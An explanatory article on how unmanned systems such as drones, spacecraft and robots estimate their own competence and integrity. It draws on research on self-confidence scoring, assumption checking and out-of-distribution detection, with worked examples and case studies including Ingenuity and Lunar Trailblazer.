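# Self-assessment by autonomous systems: knowing the limits of one's own capabilities and detecting tampering

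## What self-assessment means when no human is on site

An unmanned system is a vehicle or installation that senses, decides and acts with no person on board or on site, such as a survey drone, space probe, driverless car or remote monitoring station. Self-assessment is the system's estimate of whether it can do its task and whether its hardware, software, stored data and sensing are still as its owners intended. Human operators make such estimates all the time, often without noticing, when they listen to an engine or tap a gauge that looks wrong. When nobody is present, engineers have to design the machine to make these estimates and give it a rule for acting on them.

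### The loop, and where assessment attaches to it

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act towards goals that people or other systems have assigned. For most purposes, four steps are enough to describe this process: sense, estimate, plan and act.

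A hypothetical survey drone is mapping land beyond the reach of its operator's radio. It has one hour of work left, then a half-hour flight home. Its satellite receiver gives a position five times a second. The random noise on each axis has a standard deviation of 2 metres, so about two thirds of the readings for that axis fall within 2 metres of the true value.

In every cycle, the software predicts the drone's new position from its last position and speed, compares the prediction with the receiver's reading, and combines the two into a best estimate. It estimates speed, heading and battery charge in a similar way. All these estimates are part of what NIST calls the world model, the system's internal representation of its surroundings, which also includes models of the system itself. A planner picks the next strip of land to cover, the motors carry the drone there, and the next readings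 show the result. The drone will receive 27,000 position updates in the remaining ninety minutes, and a check that runs on every update could be wrong each time.

The software can assess itself at each step by testing whether a reading agrees with the prediction, how uncertain the estimate has become, how likely the plan is to succeed, and whether the last action had the intended effect. Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, built the planning and acting checks into a robot's software. Each action has conditions that must hold before it starts and while it runs, and others that should hold afterwards. In their example, a small humanoid robot must have its arms down and head straight before a short dance, must stay standing throughout, and should have completed the dance at the end. For the drone, a turn at the end of a strip would need enough height to begin, wind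 below some limit during the turn, and the right heading on the way out. After each action, the robot's software also updates its estimate of how often that action succeeds. The demonstration was a proof of concept that shows where the checks fit, but it doesn't establish how accurate they are.

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) also bases the assessment on the decision-making machinery, deriving separate confidence indicators from its core components so that a low overall rating can be traced to the component responsible.

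### Three questions

An unmanned system needs to determine from these checks whether it can do the task, whether it can trust its own parts and inputs, and what it should do now.

The first question is about competence, the ability to meet a stated performance standard on a given task in given conditions. Some papers call this competency or proficiency. The drone is competent for its survey if it can map the remaining strips within the hour, in today's wind, without gaps between the images. A claim of competence holds only under its stated conditions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a claim for an invented doughnut truck that has to evade a motorcycle gang. The claim covers a range of 80 km, a load of 200 kg, a top speed of 50 km/h, and roadside sensors working at between 0 and 30 °C. *Self-assessment of Proficiency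 of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich, 2020) likewise ties proficiency to the combination of goal, system and environment. If any of these changes, the system can stop being competent even though every component still works.

That usually happens in unfamiliar conditions, meaning conditions outside those for which engineers designed and tested the system. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity encountered such conditions on its 72nd flight. Its designers had assumed that its navigation camera would track visual features on flat, pebbly ground. According to NASA, the helicopter was by then flying over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples, and it most likely crashed because the camera had too few visual features to track.

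The second question is whether the system has integrity, meaning that its hardware, software, stored data and sensing are as authorised and unaltered. The drone has integrity if it is running the software its operator installed, on undamaged parts, with accurate readings. A fault is an unintended failure, such as a cracked solder joint in the receiver. Tampering is deliberate alteration of the system or its inputs, such as when a transmitter on a nearby hill feeds the receiver a false satellite signal. Both impair the drone and can produce the same symptom, for example a position that drifts slowly sideways. The difference matters when designing checks because an attacker, unlike a fault, can study the checks and choose an alteration they won't detect.

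What to do now depends on both of the earlier answers, and neither is enough to decide it alone. A drone whose survey camera has died is impaired but can probably still fly home normally, while a drone in perfect condition may have to give up the survey because of a thunderstorm ahead. The choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be and which fallbacks (landing, stopping, returning) are still available.

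Systems that mix up the questions can fail badly, as the lunar lander of the Japanese company ispace did. As the lander approached its landing site, it crossed a crater rim, and its sensor correctly measured a jump in altitude of about 3 km. According to ispace, the software attributed the mismatch with its expected altitude to an abnormal sensor value and rejected the sensor's later readings. SpaceNews reported that the company's chief technology officer said his team had deliberately chosen this behaviour to protect the lander against a failed sensor. The software treated terrain that the programmers had not allowed for, which is a matter for the first question, as a sensor fault, and discarded the readings that could have corrected its altitude estimate.

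That was a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing is wrong. A miss is the absence of an alarm when something is wrong, as when a damaged battery cell leaves the drone without enough energy to get home but the gauge still shows enough. For a given check, a more sensitive threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. When the output is a probability, the test is calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the drone rates a hundred strips as 80% likely to succeed and completes sixty of them, it is overconfident. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so a single crash or success is little evidence of it.

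### What the absence of people changes

Much of the research on self-assessment assumes that the system can communicate with a person. The robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) moved through corridors, where it was competent, and laboratory rooms, where it was not. In unfamiliar surroundings, it asked a human whether it was performing well and generalised from the answers. Frasca and colleagues' robot also reports its limits to an instructor. Both designs are sensible, but neither robot can fall back on a person when the communication link fails.

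Communication links can fail, and some are too slow even when they work. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, written for a NATO research group, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) consider a military vehicle or drone whose communications an enemy is jamming, or whose own side has ordered radio silence. They conclude that sending data to distant analysts and waiting for instructions is often infeasible, and that contact may at times be impossible. Distance also causes delays. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity began its last descent 19 seconds into the flight and was on the ground by 32 seconds, according to NASA's reconstruction. The investigators said they were 100 million miles away, a distance that a radio signal takes about nine minutes to travel one way.

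The lack of anyone to inspect or repair the machine matters just as much. In NIST's list of human roles around a robot, an operator works out why the robot is in difficulty and hands it to a mechanic if the fault is in the hardware or software. Without a mechanic, a diagnosis is useful only as far as the system can act on it, by switching to a spare part, restarting a computer or working without the failed part. There is also less evidence to diagnose from, because nobody is there to smell burning insulation or see a bent rotor, and the system has only its own sensors. Håvard Grip, first pilot of the Ingenuity helicopter, told NASA that "you don't have any black boxes or eyewitnesses". Images of the damaged blades arrived six days after the helicopter's last flight.

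Finally, nobody is there to guard the machine. NIST's list of roles includes bystanders, whose intentions are unknown and may be hostile, and the system may have to protect itself from them. An adversary with physical access can open the case, swap a memory chip or cover a lens, and has more time to do it if no one is watching. How serious each of these problems is depends on the kind of system.

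| System | Somebody to ask | Somebody to inspect or repair | An adversary's physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey drone | Only within radio range, and jamming can end that | Nobody in flight, a technician between flights | Hard in flight, easy after a landing away from base |
| Spacecraft | Yes, with delays of seconds to hours and gaps in coverage | Almost never; ground staff can only send commands | Next to none after launch |
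| Driverless car | Usually, over a mobile network that can drop out | A technician, often within hours | Anyone on the street can reach it |
| Unattended ground station | Sometimes, over a weak or intermittent link | Visits weeks or months apart | Complete, often with no witness |

The ground station is probably the hardest case for integrity, since NIST describes unattended ground sensors as working in the field for 30 days or more. It is also the easiest to stop safely, because it can switch itself off without crashing. A car can often pull over. NIST notes that an emergency stop, which cuts power to everything that moves, may suit an unmanned aircraft only while it is on the ground. A spacecraft must keep its solar arrays pointed at the Sun even when it has stopped everything else.

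### The judge is part of the thing judged

All of this would be manageable if the self-assessment were reliable. But whatever breaks the system may also break its self-assessment, which runs on the same computer as the task, uses the same sensors and battery, and was built by the same engineers.

This is true even when the system is undamaged. Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on a task into those that designers considered and those they did not. While the design assumptions hold, the system should perform about as well as its designers expected. When one fails, the chance of success drops, often drastically, and a self-assessment that rests on the same assumptions will not reflect the drop. If the drone's energy model leaves out icing, so does its estimate of whether it can get home, and that estimate will be too optimistic when ice forms.

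Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe that cost $72 million (NPR, 2026), illustrates the problem. According to NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025), the failures began with a false alarm. The on-board overvoltage protection had too low a threshold and tripped when there was no overvoltage. A power specialist had found the correct threshold during development, but it never reached the flight software. The false alarms led to resets. The probe's safe mode, a reduced state meant to keep the spacecraft alive while people work on a problem, had a sign error that pointed the solar arrays away from the Sun. Controllers corrected the pointing but not the stored setting, so every reset brought the error back.

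The radio then restarted in the wrong configuration. For four hours, controllers could see the probe's carrier signal and had the corrections ready to send, but the radio did not accept commands. It came up correctly on its third restart, but the battery gave out within five minutes.

The board judged that any one of these anomalies might have been recoverable, given enough time. Many of them were in the systems meant to protect the spacecraft: the alarm, the response to the alarm, and the safe state that followed. An engineer on site could have seen which way the arrays faced.

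The battery's charge was better evidence. The NASA board noted that a specialist who reviewed it at any time between separation from the rocket and loss of signal would have seen serious cause for concern. A falling charge can be detected without relying on the voltage threshold or the sign convention in the pointing commands, so it could have exposed an error in either. Checks that depend as little as possible on what they are checking are a designer's main remedy, but only a partial one, since two checks on one spacecraft still share a power supply.

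An intelligent opponent makes self-assessment harder. Kott and colleagues assume that an attacker has already compromised at least one of the vehicle's computers. They expect the hostile software to look for the defending software and destroy it, and they accept that the defending software may damage the computer it is protecting. As far as they knew in 2019, nobody had yet built the kind of system they were designing. Their assumption is still sound for any machine that an adversary can reach. But software that has been replaced can report that it is intact, so each integrity check needs another to verify it. Engineers end this regress with a root of trust, a small part of the device that they have to assume is trustworthy because the other integrity checks depend on it.

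The survey drone faces a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the transmitter on the hill shifts the drone's position readings by a few centimetres at each update, far less than the 2 metres of ordinary noise. The drone uses those readings to calculate its distance from home, its ground speed and the energy it needs to return, so all of these figures will be wrong but consistent with one another. To detect the error, the drone needs a sensor that the false signal does not affect, such as a camera that tracks the ground passing below.

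## Estimating whether a task is within the system's ability

Estimating competence takes five steps. The designers write down the performance standard, then list the operating limits, which are the conditions they designed and tested the system for. Before the task, the software predicts the outcome and compares it with the standard. During the task, it repeats the prediction if conditions change, and afterwards it compares the prediction with the result. Software can carry out the last three steps alone, but the first two depend on people, and an error in either affects every later step.

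### The standard and the limits

"Survey the area" is too vague to be a performance standard, because no measurement could show that the drone had failed. A usable standard would be to photograph the remaining strips within 60 minutes, leave no gaps between the images, and start the half-hour flight home with enough charge to fly for 40 minutes. Israelsen and colleagues list similar standards for their doughnut truck, such as the expected delivery time, the rate of successful deliveries and the acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts. They distinguish what a system achieves from how it does so, since a truck can arrive on time by speeding. They also warn that requirements added later, such as saving fuel or avoiding potholes, can harm performance if the designers didn't allow for them.

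The operating limits for the drone might include wind below 10 metres per second, air temperature above freezing, enough daylight for the camera, and ground with enough visible texture to navigate by. Each limit needs a measurement that shows whether it holds. A thermometer measures temperature, and the software can estimate wind from how far the drone has to tilt to stay on course. Ice on the propellers is harder to detect, because a small drone has no ice sensor and the only sign is a higher power draw. Some limits will have no measurement. Israelsen and colleagues consider it practically impossible to guarantee every design assumption in every situation, so they think it is more useful to ask how likely an assumption is to fail and how much harm that would do.

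### Predicting the outcome before departure

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines self-confidence as a machine's perceived ability to achieve its goals, after allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution. The paper's framework, FaMSeC, splits self-confidence into five factors, each tied to one stage of planning and acting.

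| Factor | What it measures | What would lower it for the survey drone |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the task | How well the software turned the user's command into goals | A map with an ambiguous boundary |
| Model quality | How closely predictions match what the sensors then report | A battery that drains faster than the energy model predicts |
| Solver quality | How close the plan comes to one from a trusted planner | Too little computing time to compare routes |
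| Outcome assessment | By how much the plan is likely to beat or miss the standard | A strong headwind in the forecast |
| Past experience | How similar tasks turned out, compared with expectations | No earlier flights over hilly ground |

Solver quality matters on small machines because their planners often have to stop before they find the best plan. To measure it, engineers first run a slow, trusted planner on many example tasks and train a statistical model to predict how well that planner would do on a new task. The system then compares its own plan's expected result with that prediction.

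By 2022, researchers had studied methods for only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. Israelsen and Ahmed note that this work assumed the other factors were ideal, for example that the models described the task perfectly. They also report a study in which 255 people each decided, in 40 simulated cases, whether to send out the doughnut truck. Seeing one or both scores considerably raised people's totals, had a smaller positive effect on their trust, and barely changed their decision time. The scores evidently gave people useful information, though everyone in the study could still cancel the trip.

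Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) extends the outcome factor to any result that users can rank from worse to better, such as a finishing time. The software simulates the whole task many times, varying wind, sensor noise and other uncertain quantities between runs. It then compares how far the good runs beat the standard with how far the bad runs miss it.

For a time limit, let mᵢ be the margin of run i, meaning the limit minus the finishing time, so that a late run has a negative margin. For N runs, the two averages are:

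U = (1/N) × Σ max(0, mᵢ)

L = (1/N) × Σ max(0, −mᵢ)

U counts only the time by which runs beat the limit, and L only the time by which they miss it. Statisticians call them the upper and lower partial moments, which *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) describes as probability-weighted deviations above or below a target. GOA starts from the ratio U/L. Because this ratio grows without limit as L approaches zero, Israelsen and Ahmed put it through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into a fixed range. The simplest version for a range of 0 to 1 applies the standard logistic function to the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces to:

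score = U / (U + L)

Suppose the drone's software simulates the survey ten times against the 60-minute limit. Eight runs take 56 minutes, one takes 70 and one takes 74. U is 8 × 4 / 10 = 3.2 minutes and L is (10 + 14) / 10 = 2.4 minutes. The ratio U / L is 1.33, and the score U / (U + L) is 3.2 / 5.6, or 0.57.

Eight of the ten runs met the standard, so the score of 0.57 is not the probability of success. If the two late runs had each been one minute late, the score would have been 0.94 with the same eight successes. This sensitivity to the size of a miss is useful when being very late is worse than being slightly late, but it also rules out testing the raw score for calibration as if it were a probability.

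With this ratio, large gains in good runs can hide serious failures. If the eight successful runs took 40 minutes each and the other two still took 70 and 74, the score would rise to 0.87, even though the drone would overrun just as often and by just as much. For a limit that the drone must not cross, such as its energy reserve, it is safer to act on the fraction of runs that cross it. Ten runs are also too few to find rare problems. A failure with a 5% chance per flight has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of them.

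### Repeating the estimate during the task

A forecast made at take-off becomes outdated when the wind rises or an obstacle appears. Repeating the whole simulation every second would leave a small computer little capacity for anything else. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes a method called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), which repeats the simulation only when the system observes something that was unlikely under its model.

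The trigger is the surprise index. If p(x) is the probability that the model gave to each possible observation x, the index for an actual observation e is the total probability of everything less likely than e:

SI(e) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x for which p(x) < p(e)

The index runs from 0 for the most surprising observation to 1 for the least surprising. Suppose the model predicts that the drone will be 6,000 metres along its route after ten minutes, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 100 metres. If the drone is actually at 5,900 metres, the index is 0.32, because about 32% of the distribution lies at least that far from the centre. At 5,800 metres, the index is about 0.046. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second reading would trigger a new assessment.

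Before departure, ET-GOA simulates the task, stores the predicted state for each moment and calculates a first GOA score. At every step of the task, it looks up the stored prediction and calculates the index for each quantity the designer has chosen. If the lowest index is below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from the current state, stores the new predictions and calculates a new score.

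Conlon and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle delivering supplies across a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could disable the vehicle, and dust made its movements less predictable. The vehicle chose among three destinations at random, by a single GOA before departure, or by ET-GOA, and made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, GOA and ET-GOA did equally well, and both led to more deliveries than random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the vehicle's knowledge, ET-GOA led to significantly more deliveries than the other two methods. Its trigger used the number of craters and dust zones in view, so the vehicle could reassess before it drove into one. In a further test, the score fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

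*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a later set of trials that measured how long the repeated assessments took. A wheeled robot in a detailed simulator had 60 seconds of driving time to reach its goal. Its model of the course lacked a stretch of rough ground and a wall that blocked the way. The surprise check took 0.003 seconds on average, while each new GOA, which consisted of ten simulated runs, took about 46 seconds on a desktop computer.

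The researchers tried seven thresholds. At 0, the robot made only its first assessment, and at 1 it reassessed almost continuously. Higher thresholds reduced the error in the score (a correlation of −0.75 between threshold and error) but increased the share of time the robot spent assessing (a correlation of 0.86). A threshold close to zero balanced the two well. The researchers suggested that a Mars rover might need a more sensitive setting than a food-delivery robot, for which the extra assessments would cause needless delays.

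These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the researchers measured error against a GOA that the same simulator recomputed at every step, not against whether the robot reached its goal. They also left assessment time out of the driving time. This time matters for a drone, which must either hover and use up its battery during an assessment or continue on a plan that may no longer be sound.

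False triggers add to the time spent on assessments. Even a perfect model produces an index below 0.05 in one check out of twenty. At one check per second, that is about 180 triggers an hour for a single quantity, and 180 assessments of 46 seconds would take more than two hours. In the trials, setting a minimum spread for the model's predictions reduced this problem, because small deviations no longer counted as surprising. However, a wider spread also delays the detection of real problems.

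In live trials, a robot drove over sandbags or encountered a cardboard box, with 20 runs per condition. The surprise check gave results similar to those in simulation, with lower values when the model did not include the obstacle. However, the robot relied on fixed cameras around the room to track its position, markers to identify the obstacles, and a separate laptop to do the calculations. The team then gave ten demonstrations of the full method with a threshold of 0.05. Each time, the robot stopped at a box and reported "very bad confidence". After a researcher steered it around the box, it reported "very good confidence" and finished the course. The low score was correct, but the robot had no software for planning a detour, so it would have stayed in front of the box if nobody had taken over.

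### Checking the assumptions one by one

ET-GOA detects a deviation from the forecast but does not identify which design assumption failed. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues start from the design assumptions.

1. The designers list what each decision-making program takes for granted. In one of their robots, the mapping program assumed that camera images were up to date and had little noise, the route planner assumed that other objects stayed still, and the motor controller assumed that the robot moved straight at the expected speed.
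2. They write a small check for each assumption, called an alignment checker. They also write a few progress checkers, which measure how far or how fast the robot has gone, to catch problems that nobody listed.
3. While the robot works, the software combines each new alignment result with earlier ones, so that one noisy reading has less influence. Cao and colleagues gave 70% of the weight to the newest result and 30% to the running value.
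4. The software searches its records of past runs for moments when the checks gave similar results. For each one, it looks up how long the rest of that run took, compared with what the planner had expected.
5. It applies those ratios to the current plan and calculates the probability of meeting the standard.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic. The software multiplies the planner's estimate of the remaining time by the ratio from a past run, then adds the time already spent to get a predicted total. Suppose the drone has flown for 30 minutes and the planner expects another 25. The four most similar moments in its records have ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6, and the software weights them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the closest match counting most. The predicted totals are 55, 57.5, 65 and 70 minutes. Only the first two meet the 60-minute standard, so the estimated probability of success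 is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70%. Unlike the GOA score, this figure is meant as a probability, and engineers can test its calibration.

Cao and colleagues applied the method to two simulated robots and one real one.

| | Simulated robot looking for its charger | Simulated robot in a grid maze | Robot arm arranging blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | Set limits on moves and collisions | Nine blocks in place within 300 seconds |
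| Training runs | 82, in two mazes | 1,650, with at most one wrong assumption about the maze | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings |
| Test runs | 82, in two other mazes | 1,500, with two wrong assumptions | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings |
| Field of view | The whole maze, from above | Neighbouring squares only | The whole table, from above |

In the charger task, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. In all three studies, halfway through the allotted time, the method distinguished well between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. It did so much earlier for the charger robot and the arm, whose cameras showed the entire workspace from the start. The robot in the grid maze had to move around before its checks could find a mismatch. A survey drone is more like the grid-maze robot, because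 it sees only the ground below and will discover most problems when it reaches them.

The alignment checkers gave earlier warnings than the progress checkers. When the researchers added camera noise 60 seconds into a run, the prediction based on alignment fell immediately, while the prediction based on progress stayed high for much longer because the first minute had gone well.

Other sudden changes revealed weaknesses in the alignment checkers. Cao and colleagues damaged the simulated robot's drive so that it went in circles, with a pull to one side more than twice as strong as any in the training runs. The checkers detected the violation, but the software kept predicting success for a considerable time because its records contained nothing comparable. The grid maze had no alignment checker for hitting walls. The robot began hitting them often after move 29, but the alignment-based prediction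 did not respond until move 36.

The robot arm failed in a different way. A researcher moved each block just before the arm could grasp it, and the checker for detecting moving objects did not work properly. The alignment-based prediction remained favourable. The progress checkers detected within 30 to 40 seconds that the arm was making no progress, which is a good reason to include them. They are also easy to write, and they work even when nobody has identified the cause of the problem.

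Self-assessment of this kind takes a lot of work. It required more than 2,700 lines of code for the charger robot, while the programs that drove the robot came to about 1,100. Some of that work was unnecessary, because the sensor checks alone separated successes from failures well. But the researchers varied only the camera and the wheels in those tests, and a drone that mainly faces wind and icing would need a different selection of checks. Designers must also know what their programs assume, which is difficult with purchased software and harder still with trained neural networks, whose limits need their own checks.

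### Predicting whether the prediction is right

A wrong prediction is less dangerous if the system can recognise it as doubtful. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's forecast of success or failure was correct. It used four inputs: how closely the past runs resembled the current one, how confident the first prediction was, how much of the predicted total time had passed, and how much of the task was complete.

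The two measures used were AUC and calibration error. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Model | AUC, charger task | Calibration error, charger task | AUC, robot arm | Calibration error, robot arm |
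|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First prediction, more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First prediction, recalibrated | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second-level model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The first model's probabilities for the robot arm were off by an average of 24 percentage points, so a designer could not have relied on a stated 70%. Recalibration, adjusting the probabilities with a curve fitted to further results, nearly eliminated the error but did not make the model better at separating successes from failures.

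Cao and colleagues present the second-level model as an improvement on both counts, but the two models' AUCs measure different things. The first model's AUC measures how well it separates runs that succeed from runs that fail, while the second's measures how well it separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The second model's AUC of 0.948 therefore means that the software could usually identify which of its forecasts were unreliable, which is useful if the system can act cautiously in doubtful cases. The rise from 0.774 does not mean that the arm became that much better at predicting success.

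Leaving out the first model's confidence reduced the AUC less than leaving out any of the other three inputs, from 0.939 to 0.925 in the charger task and from 0.948 to 0.941 for the arm. How familiar the situation was and how far the task had progressed were better guides to reliability than the model's confidence in its forecast. The evidence is still limited, because the arm's almost 14,000 data samples were successive moments in only about sixty runs of one task.

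### Comparing the prediction with the result

After a run, the software can calculate how much time actually remained at each moment, divide that by the remaining time the planner had predicted, and add the ratio to the records it uses for the next prediction. Frasca and colleagues' robot does something similar at a smaller scale when it updates the success rate of each action.

These records are biased toward success when vehicles can be lost. Suppose a fleet makes twenty flights in strong wind, and two drones crash without sending back any data. The records will show eighteen successful flights and no failures, so the software will estimate a 100% chance of success in strong wind, although only 90% of the flights succeeded. Operators need to record each lost vehicle as a failure, with the best available record of the conditions, or the software will become overconfident in dangerous conditions.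 Simulated failures can fill some of the gap, as they did for Cao and colleagues' charger robot, but only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the failure accurately.

### When the model and the list are wrong

Every simulation contains its designers' mistakes. In Conlon and colleagues' delivery trials, the model used for self-assessment was a copy of the test environment with the same rules of movement but some of the obstacles missing. The trials therefore tested whether the method copes with missing facts about the surroundings, but not with wrong physics, which is harder.

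Icing on the survey drone shows why. The energy model predicts that the drone will use 1% of its battery per minute, but ice raises this to 1.4%. After 20 minutes, 72% is left instead of 80%. The surprise index drops and correctly triggers a new assessment. The new simulation starts from the actual charge of 72% but still assumes 1% per minute, so it predicts 72 minutes of flight. On a 50-minute survey, the drone still has 30 minutes of work and a 30-minute flight home. The simulation predicts that it will start home with enough charge for 42 minutes. The standard is 40, so the drone passes the assessment. At the actual rate, the 72% charge will last only about 51 minutes, and the drone needs 60. Each new assessment will repeat the error until the software measures the actual consumption rate and updates the model with it.

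Designers can also vary the model's battery, wind and drag figures from run to run, so that the spread of outcomes reflects their uncertainty about the physics. This only accounts for the quantities they think to vary. Assumption-alignment tracking has the same limit, because an assumption that nobody lists has no checker. Cao and colleagues also left some known assumptions unchecked. They wrote no check for the position of the charger robot's camera, or for the calibration of the arm's camera, which was too difficult to verify during a run.

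The last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity is a good test of these methods because it most likely failed on a known assumption. The navigation system assumed that the ground would have enough features for its camera to track, and NASA considers the lack of such features the most likely cause of the failure.

A simulation before take-off would have warned of this only if it included the texture of the sand. If it had modelled pebbly ground, every simulated flight could have landed safely and produced a perfect GOA score. During the flight, the surprise index would have depended on the quantities chosen for it. The helicopter's estimated position is a poor choice because that estimate depends on the same camera. An index based on the number of tracked features would probably have fallen as the ground became smoother.

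Assumption-alignment tracking fits the case better. The assumption that the ground has enough features to track is easy to write down, and navigation software that tracks features can also count them. Predicting the consequences of a violation is harder. As with the simulated robot that drove in circles, a checker may detect a violation but have no record of a similar flight from which to judge whether the helicopter will land safely.

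The flight was also too short for a GOA, since it was over within 32 seconds and one GOA took 46 seconds on a desktop computer in the wheeled-robot trials. For failures this fast, the software needs a simple threshold on the number of tracked features and a response prepared in advance. Planners should make the fuller assessment before take-off, when they can compare images of the ground along the route with terrain where the camera is known to work, and can still choose another route.

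## Checking learned perception and control for unfamiliar conditions

A trained neural network doesn't come with a list of assumptions that a designer could check. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the correct answers for thousands of examples. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the operating conditions. The network still has limits, but engineers have to infer them from the training data and the network's behavior.

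Suppose the survey drone has a network that looks for emergency landing spots. For each patch of ground in the camera image, it scores two classes, "clear" and "obstructed". It learned them from pictures of summer farmland, but the drone is now above a frozen lake dusted with snow. The drone's software needs some sign that the network's scores may be worthless here.

### Why a confident output can be wrong

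The network's confidence is the obvious sign to try, because it costs nothing extra. Most classification networks calculate it with the softmax function, which converts raw scores into percentages. If z₁ is the raw score for "clear" and z₂ the raw score for "obstructed", then:

confidence in "clear" = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

Raw scores of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 98%. This percentage compares the two classes and doesn't measure how similar the image is to the training images. The percentages for the two classes always add up to 100, so the classifier has to treat the lake as clear or obstructed ground, although neither class included thin ice.

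Confidence can even grow as images become less familiar. The raw scores are usually weighted sums of features, measurements that the network's inner layers extract from the image. If smooth ground raised the score for "clear" in training, ice smoother than any field can raise it further. A gap of 8 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 99.97%, and the system then rates the frozen lake above every other landing spot on the flight.

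Recalibration nearly eliminated the calibration error in Cao and colleagues' robot arm, but it doesn't solve this problem because engineers fit the correction curve to familiar cases. Rejecting low-confidence answers, one of the standard methods Dario and colleagues list, helps with ambiguous images in which two classes score about the same, but not with the lake.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

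A more direct check compares the features of the current image with those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large only if that feature rarely varies so much:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of features for the current image, μ is their average over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose the landing network had only two features, which varied independently. The first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with features of 12 and 7 is 2 units above average on both, but that is one standard deviation for the first feature and four for the second. D² is therefore 1² + 4² = 17, and the second feature contributes 16 of that.

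A simpler version stores the range of each feature over the training images and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that this works slightly better if engineers first remove the training images that the network gets wrong, which tend to be outliers that widen the ranges. On average across 54 test scenarios, the check then caught 77% of the network's errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were correct either way.

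Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that do the same job but start training from different random points, and measure how much their outputs differ. Training makes the networks give similar answers on familiar images, but it has much less of this effect on unfamiliar ones. If five networks estimate the drone's height above a field as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres, the standard deviation is 1.4 metres. If they give 25, 38, 46, 60 and 71 metres above the lake, it is 16 metres, and the software should not use the average. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a drain on a small battery. Networks that share training data can also make the same mistake, so their estimates can be close together but wrong.

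Measuring reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. The error is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The autoencoder is trained only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. But plain images are easy to rebuild even when they are unfamiliar. For example, the smooth sand that probably caused the Mars helicopter Ingenuity's camera-based navigation to fail might have produced a very low reconstruction error.

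Simple image statistics could do better in that case. Dario and colleagues built a check for a network that finds runways during landing. It measures the brightness, colour saturation, information content and amount of edges in each image, and raises an alarm if any of them is more extreme than in nearly all training images. Featureless sand could trigger the alarm because it has few edges. But the check can't distinguish a runway from a road, because it doesn't identify what the image shows.

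Before using any of these methods, engineers need to know what is in the training data. Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 runway images with the range of approach positions and angles they had declared as operating limits, and found that only 64% of the images fell within it. They removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the checks would have learned to treat some approaches outside those limits as familiar.

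### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Engineers still have to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a record of normal runs.

1. Engineers make n normal flights that play no part in training and record the highest score from each.
2. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
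4. On later flights, the software raises an alarm if the score exceeds that value.

The method guarantees that a new normal flight will set off the alarm with a probability of at most α. Suppose the engineers make 19 flights and accept a 10% false-alarm rate. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If the three highest scores were 6.1, 6.8 and 7.9, the threshold is 6.8. When a new normal flight is added to the ranking, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top two, so the probability is 2 in 20.

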